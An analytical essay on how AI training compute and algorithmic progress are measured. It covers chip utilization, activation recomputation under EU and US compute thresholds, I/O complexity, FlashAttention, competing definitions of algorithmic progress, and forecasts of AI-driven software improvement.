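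At 1.1× a year, utilization would grow by a factor of 1.8 in six years, while training compute, at 4.17× a year, would grow about 5,000-fold. Leaving utilization out therefore makes little difference to an explanation of compute growth. But the 1.1× rate can't measure the value of systems work, because the 1.69× growth in the number of chips also depends on methods that keep utilization from falling as clusters grow, and the decomposition attributes that growth entirely to the chips.

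The close match between the last two rows of the table is only weak evidence against a rise in utilization, because the ranges are wide. If utilization had risen, training compute should have grown faster than the other three factors combined. The comparison would also be partly circular for any model whose compute was calculated from its chips, training time and an assumed utilization.

Utilization does not fall under algorithms either, because Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes algorithms only as reducing the computation needed for the same capabilities. In Epoch AI's accounts, a better schedule therefore raises total training compute but does not appear under any named cause.

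Comparisons of computing capacity have a related problem, because peak speed alone doesn't determine how fast a supercomputer can train a model. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown by 2.5× a year since 2019, and that xAI's Colossus could complete GPT-3's training run in under two hours. Finishing in two hours would require 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 110,000 H100s at 40% utilization. GPT-3's batches had 1,536 texts, so about 72 chips would have to share the work on each text. Colossus may have the necessary peak speed, but whether it could train GPT-3 that fast depends on the parallelism software.

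### What legal thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count FLOP in more detail than the Act does, and an annex covers recomputation and precision.

The annex lists "recomputation of activations to save memory" among the examples of compute that developers need not include. It also says that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision".

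Excluding recomputation can determine whether a model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Suppose a training run requires 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula and recomputes every activation. The chips perform about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer may report 8 × 10²⁴ and stay below the threshold. The same applies to any run with full recomputation that the formula puts between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

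Under the Commission's precision rule, a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. On Nvidia's GB300, a laboratory that uses its chips equally well in both formats would reach 10²⁵ FLOP with 4-bit arithmetic in as little as a sixth of the time it would take with BF16. Kim and colleagues instead count BF16-equivalent FLOP. If 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as BF16, a 4-bit run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP comes to 6.7 × 10²⁴ in their unit, which is below the threshold. The Commission's rule is easier to apply. It also tracks what the model learns more closely, because the loss depends much more on the number of operations than on the number of bits.

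Developers may estimate compute either from the model's architecture or from the number of chips, training time, peak speed and utilization, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. In one example, the European Commission takes 370,000 H100-hours, assumes 50% utilization and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The 30% margin would cover a true utilization between 35% and 65%, but not the 21% reported for Beam. Utilization measured by counters on the chips would include recomputed work, which the developer would have to subtract to benefit from the exclusion.

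DeepSeek-V4's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. That figure leaves out attention, and the guidelines also count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data that isn't public. The total is therefore probably above 10²⁵, even though DeepSeek could exclude the compute used to recompute activations. The guidelines also exclude compute used for research into more efficient training methods, such as the experiments behind a new schedule or optimizer.

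The American state laws set a higher threshold and give less detail on how to count compute. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA (2025), an archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording in an amendment that the governor signed in March 2026. The amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has the same threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

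The California and New York definitions mention neither recomputation nor the number of bits. They cover integer as well as floating-point operations, so a laboratory can't avoid the threshold by training in an integer format, and nothing in them suggests a discount for low precision. Whether they include recomputation is less clear. The chips perform the repeated operations during training, so a literal reading would include them, but a developer could argue that they add nothing to the quantity of computing that produced the model. The answer would determine whether the law applies to a fully recomputed run of between 7.5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP by the 6ND formula.

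California's yearly review of its definition of a frontier model could settle this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can work out their status before training begins and whether outsiders can check it. Excluding recomputation would help developers work out their status, because they know the planned parameters and tokens in advance but may change the recomputation settings when a run exceeds its memory. But it could make checking harder for outsiders who see only how busy the chips are.

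## Arguments over whether to call this algorithmic progress

People who study AI progress disagree about whether to call methods such as ZeRO and DualPipe algorithmic. Some would, because computer science judges algorithms by memory use and data movement as well as arithmetic. Others would keep the term for methods that reduce FLOP. One compromise is to report several measures instead of one. A legal threshold doesn't have to settle what "algorithmic" means, because it only needs a rule that developers can apply.

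### Counting data movement as well as arithmetic

Introductory courses compare algorithms by the number of operations they perform, which is a good guide to running time only if moving data takes little time. In *I/O Complexity*, Hong and Kung (1981) analyzed data movement separately from operations. They modeled a machine with a fast memory that holds S numbers and an unlimited slow memory, and asked how many transfers between the two a computation needs.

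"I/O Complexity: The Red-Blue Pebble Game" models the movement of data between fast and slow memory as a game played on a diagram of the computation, in which each point stands for one operation and its result. A red pebble marks a result in fast memory and a blue pebble marks one in slow memory. The player can put a red pebble on a point if all the results it depends on already have red pebbles, but can never have more than S red pebbles on the diagram. Loading or storing a number counts as one transfer, while computing and deleting count as none.

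For ordinary multiplication of two n-by-n matrices, Hong and Kung proved that the number of transfers between fast and slow memory must grow at least in proportion to n³/√S, where S is the size of the fast memory. *The I/O Complexity of Hybrid Algorithms for Square Matrix Multiplication* notes that this holds even if the program recomputes some values. Programs that work on square blocks come within a constant factor of the limit.

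Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way always takes about 69 billion multiplications, so the FLOP count is the same however a program reads the numbers from memory. A program that fetches a whole row and a whole column for every entry of the result reads about 137 billion numbers from slow memory. A program that loads blocks of 128 by 128 numbers and uses each number 128 times before dropping it reads about 1.1 billion.

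The theory also covers computations on many chips. Irony, Toledo and Tiskin extended the bound in 2004 to data sent between processors, according to *Minimizing Communication in Numerical Linear Algebra*, by Ballard, Demmel and colleagues. *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds* (2022) says that an algorithm's time complexity "must account for both the computation it performs and the data that it communicates". By that standard, splitting the first feed-forward matrix by columns, as Shoeybi and colleagues do, is a better algorithm than splitting it by rows, because it does the same arithmetic with one fewer exchange.

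FlashAttention, which Dao, Fu and colleagues introduced in a 2022 paper, applies the same reasoning to attention. For each token, attention computes a score for every token it can refer to, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and uses the weights to combine information from those tokens. Ordinary code writes the whole table of scores to the chip's main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in the much faster on-chip memory and never writes out the whole table.

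Computing softmax in blocks is difficult because it divides by a sum over a whole row of scores, and the chip doesn't have that sum until it reaches the last block. To prevent overflow, software also subtracts the row's largest score before taking exponentials. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running maximum and a running sum, and corrects the sum when the maximum changes. Suppose the first block of a row has the scores 1 and 2. With 2 as the maximum, the sum is e⁻¹ + e⁰, or 1.368. If the next block has a score of 3, the chip multiplies the old sum by e⁻¹ and adds e⁰, which gives 1.503. This equals e⁻² + e⁻¹ + e⁰, the sum it would have computed from the whole row at once.

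FlashAttention recomputes the attention scores in the backward pass instead of storing them. For a medium-sized GPT-2 model on an A100, Dao and colleagues report that this raised attention's arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion FLOP. But traffic to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB, and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Judged by FLOP count alone, FlashAttention would be 13% worse, even though it made attention 5.7 times as fast.

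Programs that do the same arithmetic can differ in speed by far more. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that as transistors stop shrinking, more of the growth in computer performance will have to come from software, algorithms and hardware design. One of its examples is multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture by coauthor Schardl (2023), gives these figures for a version of the example used in an MIT course.

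| Version | Seconds | Total speedup | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 | Under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 18 | 0.014% |
| C, with the loops in a different order | 178 | 118 | 0.093% |
| With compiler optimization | 55 | 385 | 0.301% |
| Final version, with parallel loops and further tuning | 0.4 | 53,292 | 41.7% |

Changing the order of the loops made the program 6.5 times as fast without removing any multiplications. The program now reads numbers that are next to each other in memory, so the processor makes better use of each block of data it fetches.

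In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei uses a broad definition, from a company's point of view. He calls anything that gives the same performance for less money a "compute multiplier", whether it changes the architecture or runs the model more efficiently on the hardware. To a company with a fixed budget, it makes no difference whether a saving comes from using fewer FLOP or running them faster. He says every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes one of about 2×, and very occasionally one of about 10×. Companies then spend the savings on better models.

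The definition makes a large difference to his figures. He cites 1.68× a year from his team's 2020 paper and says this figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. It matches Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months. He guesses that the current rate is 4× a year, and later in the essay he treats this as the yearly fall in the cost of a given performance, so it seems to include cheaper hardware. If FLOP per dollar grows by 30% a year, everything else contributes about 3.1× a year.

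A dollar measure suits Amodei's question, which was whether DeepSeek-V3 was surprisingly cheap. He says that new generations of hardware have the same effect as other multipliers, so the measure is less suitable as a definition of algorithmic progress, because it also counts gains from new chips.

The argument from computer science counts only some of these advances as algorithmic. Leiserson and colleagues put "tailoring software to hardware features" under software engineering and new models of how a machine works under algorithms. By that division, most of the tuning in Schardl's table is engineering, and so is DeepSeek's decision to reserve part of each H800 for communication. FlashAttention has a better claim to being algorithmic, because its designers wrote it for a general model with two levels of memory. So does the checkpointing schedule that provably minimizes recomputation.

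### Keeping the definition narrow

When OpenAI announced Hernandez and Brown's results in 2020, it defined algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability. OpenAI considered dollar cost a less focused measure because cheaper hardware, better utilization and improvements in cloud services also affect it.

The main advantage of the narrow definition is that it separates algorithmic efficiency from utilization, which makes double counting less likely. The narrow measure also requires only the parameter and training token counts and a test score, which laboratories publish more often than utilization.

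Another argument is that gains from systems work often depend on particular hardware, which matters for how capabilities spread. In his Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho worries that if innovations are easy to copy, novices may soon have enough compute to train models that can help them develop biological weapons. An optimizer that halves the FLOP needed for training would let them do this sooner on almost any hardware. DualPipe would help much less on other hardware, since its advantage nearly disappears on a fast enough network.

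FLOP savings don't always carry over to other compute budgets either. Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with small budgets have gained much less from new algorithms than large companies have. Some systems methods do carry over to other hardware. FlashAttention works on any chip with a small fast memory and a large slow one, although programmers have to adjust the block size, and ZeRO has remained useful through several generations of chips.

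The narrow definition also leaves out part of what made some undisputed algorithms successful. An LSTM must process a text's tokens one after another, while a transformer can process them all at once during training, which uses much more of a GPU's capacity. Most people would count this as one reason the transformer was an algorithmic advance, but it doesn't affect the FLOP count.

OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap in its own measure, noting that the breakthroughs behind a new capability may have reduced the resources needed from "totally infeasible" to merely high. A study that starts with the first successful model, as Hernandez and Brown's did with AlexNet, can't measure that reduction. OpenAI thought new capabilities generally represent more conceptual progress than later efficiency gains.

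### Does the ceiling on utilization settle the matter?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes treats systems gains separately because they have a ceiling on any given setup. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so a run at 40% can improve by at most a factor of 2.5. Gains from lower precision are also limited, because a number needs at least one bit.

Schardl's table supports this. After a 53,292-fold speedup, the final program runs at 41.7% of peak, so it can gain at most another factor of 2.4 without reducing the arithmetic. Hong and Kung also calculated that a device whose fast memory holds S numbers can speed up ordinary matrix multiplication by at most a factor proportional to √S, however fast its arithmetic is. Doubling that limit therefore requires four times as much fast memory.

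A ceiling on gains is a good reason not to extrapolate a trend, but it is of little help in deciding what counts as an algorithm. Merge sort is a standard example of an algorithm, even though it already comes close to the limit for sorting by comparison, which is at least about n log₂ n comparisons for n items when n is large. Irregular progress doesn't distinguish systems work either, since Leiserson and colleagues expect gains from software, algorithms and hardware design alike to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

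The ceiling also depends on the starting utilization. Byrnes puts innovations that make long texts practical in a separate category. He says that without them, memory demands would push utilization close to zero beyond a certain text length. If utilization would otherwise be 0.1%, the ceiling is a factor of 1,000. One of these innovations, multi-query attention, made the model somewhat worse at a fixed text length, so it would count as a loss if measured in FLOPs. Byrnes thinks the category is very important but doesn't know how to quantify it.

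Without a method that fits a large model into memory, the training run can't start, so its utilization is undefined. But the gain from such a method on a fixed compute budget is still limited. Suppose a laboratory can spend 10²⁵ FLOP on each run, its chips have 80 GB of memory, and training takes 16 bytes per parameter. Under the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the best model has 312 billion parameters and needs the memory of 63 chips. The table shows how much of the laboratory's compute is useful if it can only split a model across fewer chips. The last column gives the compute that an unrestricted laboratory would need to reach the same loss.

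| Chips that can share one model | Largest model | Useful compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 8 | 40 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 | 80 billion parameters | 5.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 63 | 315 billion parameters | 10²⁵ |

Model splitting therefore gives a gain of almost 100x at this budget, and being able to split the model across 1,000 chips would add no further memory benefit. Most of the gain comes from the first eight chips, which fit in one server. The exact numbers depend on extrapolating a scaling law far beyond its data, but any budget has a best model size, and room for a model larger than that doesn't help.

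So enabling contributions also have a ceiling, but it is much higher than 2.5 and rises with the budget. Byrnes's argument holds for systems work that raises utilization, but not in the same form for systems work that makes larger runs possible.

### Reporting several measures

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress is better understood along several axes, "including efficiency, stability, capability, and deployment cost". Some of the changes they tested, such as a simpler form of normalization, saved few FLOP but made training more stable and reliable. Others, such as training a model to follow instructions, make the model more useful without making pre-training more efficient.

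The suggestion is brief, and the four axes don't obviously include the size of the largest feasible run, which is the main benefit of pipeline and tensor parallelism. OpenAI's longer list from 2020 included training compute, dollars, the amount of data needed, the speed of training as a sign of how well learning can be divided among machines, and the cost of running the finished model.

A useful report on a training method would need to give at least the FLOP, the time on fixed hardware, the memory per chip and the new runs the method makes possible. The table gives these for four methods. It compares the zero-bubble schedule with 1F1B, and each of the other three with training without it.

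| Method and test case | FLOP performed | Speed on the same chips | Memory | New runs it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention, medium GPT-2, attention only | 13% more | 5.7× | Lower | Longer texts |
| Best zero-bubble schedule, 28.3 billion parameters | Same | 1.3× | 74 GB per chip instead of 43 | None |
| ZeRO stage 3, 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips | Same | Lower if links are slow | 1.9 GB per chip instead of 120 | Models up to 64 times as large |
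| Full recomputation, GPT-3, one text | A third more | About a quarter lower | 7.7 GB of activations instead of 275 | Larger models and batches |

Each entry in the table needs a baseline, a type of chip and a model size. FlashAttention's figure of 5.7×, for example, applies to texts of 1,024 tokens on an A100, and ZeRO's factor of 64 excludes activations. This makes the table harder to use than a single rate, but a single rate also depends on the choice of reference model.

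This approach doesn't measure total progress. Full recomputation saves memory but takes longer, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much a laboratory needs the memory. An analyst could convert every column into dollars, but the result would depend on the price of chips, which is the problem OpenAI wanted to avoid. A company could also emphasize whichever column makes it look best.

Forecasters have the more practical objection that models of AI progress usually need one number for how fast software improves, which a table with four columns doesn't provide. They could instead use two numbers, one for FLOP efficiency and one for utilization, which can't exceed 100%. They would then count the effect of enabling contributions as a change in the limit on how much compute one run can use.

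### Forecasts with a fixed stock of chips

The definition matters most in forecasts of what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Better software would make these systems more capable or more numerous, they would improve the software further, and progress might accelerate even without more chips. In the usual model, described in the Epoch AI essay, the outcome depends on the returns to research, r, defined so that doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

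Suppose that while research effort doubled five times, the FLOP needed to reach a given loss halved four times and utilization doubled twice, from 20% to 80%.

| What counts as software efficiency | Doublings | r |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP efficiency only | 4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| FLOP efficiency and utilization | 6 | 6/5 = 1.2 |

If the AI researchers' output is proportional to software efficiency, each doubling of total effort takes about 13% less time than the one before under the broad definition (r = 1.2), and about 15% more under the narrow one (r = 0.8). The choice of definition therefore determines whether the same history implies an explosion or a slowdown.

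In this example, the broad forecast fits the past but is wrong about the future, because utilization can rise only from 80% to 100%, another factor of 1.25. At the old pace, that gain would run out before research effort doubled again, and r would fall back to 0.8. The narrow forecast is slightly too slow, because faster training would still let the AI researchers run up to 1.25 times as many experiments, which would speed up the path without changing its shape.

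Gains in FLOP efficiency may not be open-ended on a fixed stock of chips either. Ho thinks software progress may be closer to 10× a year than the 3× used in earlier forecasts, which would raise estimates of r. But he points out that these forecasts don't account for how much of the measured progress came from using a few algorithms at larger scale, and that part would stop without more training compute. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, though he doesn't rule it out.

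In a related dispute, Byrnes thinks that within a given paradigm, researchers quickly get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. Others expect thousands of person-years of work to uncover improvements worth orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports his view, but he doesn't consider the evidence very strong.

AI systems have already produced some gains of the bounded kind. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write programs and repeatedly improve them according to an automatic score. It found a better way to divide a matrix multiplication into blocks, the kind of choice Hong and Kung's theory is about. This made an important routine in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster and reduced their training time by 1%.

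The first figure measures the speed of one routine, and the second measures the length of a complete run. Together they imply that the routine had taken up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. Neither figure measures a reduction in the FLOP needed for a given loss.

AlphaEvolve also discovered how to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Reducing the number of operations is algorithmic progress by anyone's definition. But the 1% saving in Gemini's training came from the better choice of blocks, which doesn't reduce the number of operations.

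Anthropic's figures are more dramatic but less informative about training large models. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which the company's models are given code that trains a small language model and must make the code run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

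This test measures how well an AI system optimizes a given program. The starting code stays the same, so the increase from 3× to 52× doesn't mean that training became 17 times as efficient anywhere else. If the 52× came entirely from doing the same arithmetic faster in the same number format, the original code must have used less than 2% of the processor's peak speed. A laboratory whose training code already runs at 40% of peak could not get a similar gain from the same skill.
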